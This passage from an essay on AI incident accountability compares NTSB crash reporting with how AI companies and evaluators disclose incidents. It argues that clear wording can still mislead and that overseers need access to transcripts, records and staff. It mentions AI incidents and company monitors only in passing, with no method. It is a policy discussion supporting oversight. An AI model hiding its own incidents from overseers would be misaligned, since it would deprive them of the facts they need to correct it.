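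An NTSB report separates the facts from the analysis, then gives a probable cause and recommendations. The board can't fine anyone or force a company to change, but the Federal Aviation Administration must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and give reasons for any it rejects. This arrangement comes close to Bovens's idea of a forum, except that another body has to impose any penalty.

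The board also investigated the 2018 Uber crash, and it stated the probable cause mostly in nouns: the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road, Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Because the board says whose failing each one was, a reader can tell what each party got wrong and whom to ask about it, even though the passage would score poorly on a count of nominalisations.

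It also shows that a report can avoid assigning legal blame and still identify who failed to do what. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's July post on its hacking incidents, which cites "a blameless postmortem culture". Anthropic didn't say who had misunderstood whom, but this didn't protect its partner, Irregular, from blame, because CyberScoop's own summary put the setup error "at the partner's end".

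An airline can't keep a crash secret, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its model did something wrong. Companies would therefore have to be required to report such incidents and keep their transcripts, and investigators would need the power to demand those transcripts.

### Where better wording stops helping

A company could follow all the advice so far and still mislead. "The head of security reviewed the network settings on 3 July and approved the test" has an agent, a date and no hedge, but it could still be false, and its grammar wouldn't reveal that. True sentences can mislead too. METR's notice about its own security troubles in 2026 begins with "attackers stole an API key", a clear active clause that rightly blames the thieves but doesn't explain how they got the key. An overseer should ask METR how that happened as readily as it would ask OpenAI.

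Rules about wording would also be easy to game. If a regulator required an agent in every sentence, companies could write "we" throughout or attribute each decision to a committee. If it required a named role, they could name the most junior person who touched the decision, much as OpenAI's report singles out its on-call staff. Requiring companies to name the person with authority to stop the activity would make it harder to use a scapegoat, though a company could still give someone that authority only on paper.

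The remaining check is access to records and staff. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because the trouble behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before anyone would have tested a finished model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the groups now doing such work at OpenAI. But Apollo is right that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as which systems its monitors cover and how staff respond to an alarm, and outsiders can't learn those by testing a model.

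For METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument held together but not whether staff had done what it described. They expect different terms for future reviews. An overseer who can set those terms could start by asking for the messages behind one disputed decision and an hour with the people who sent them.
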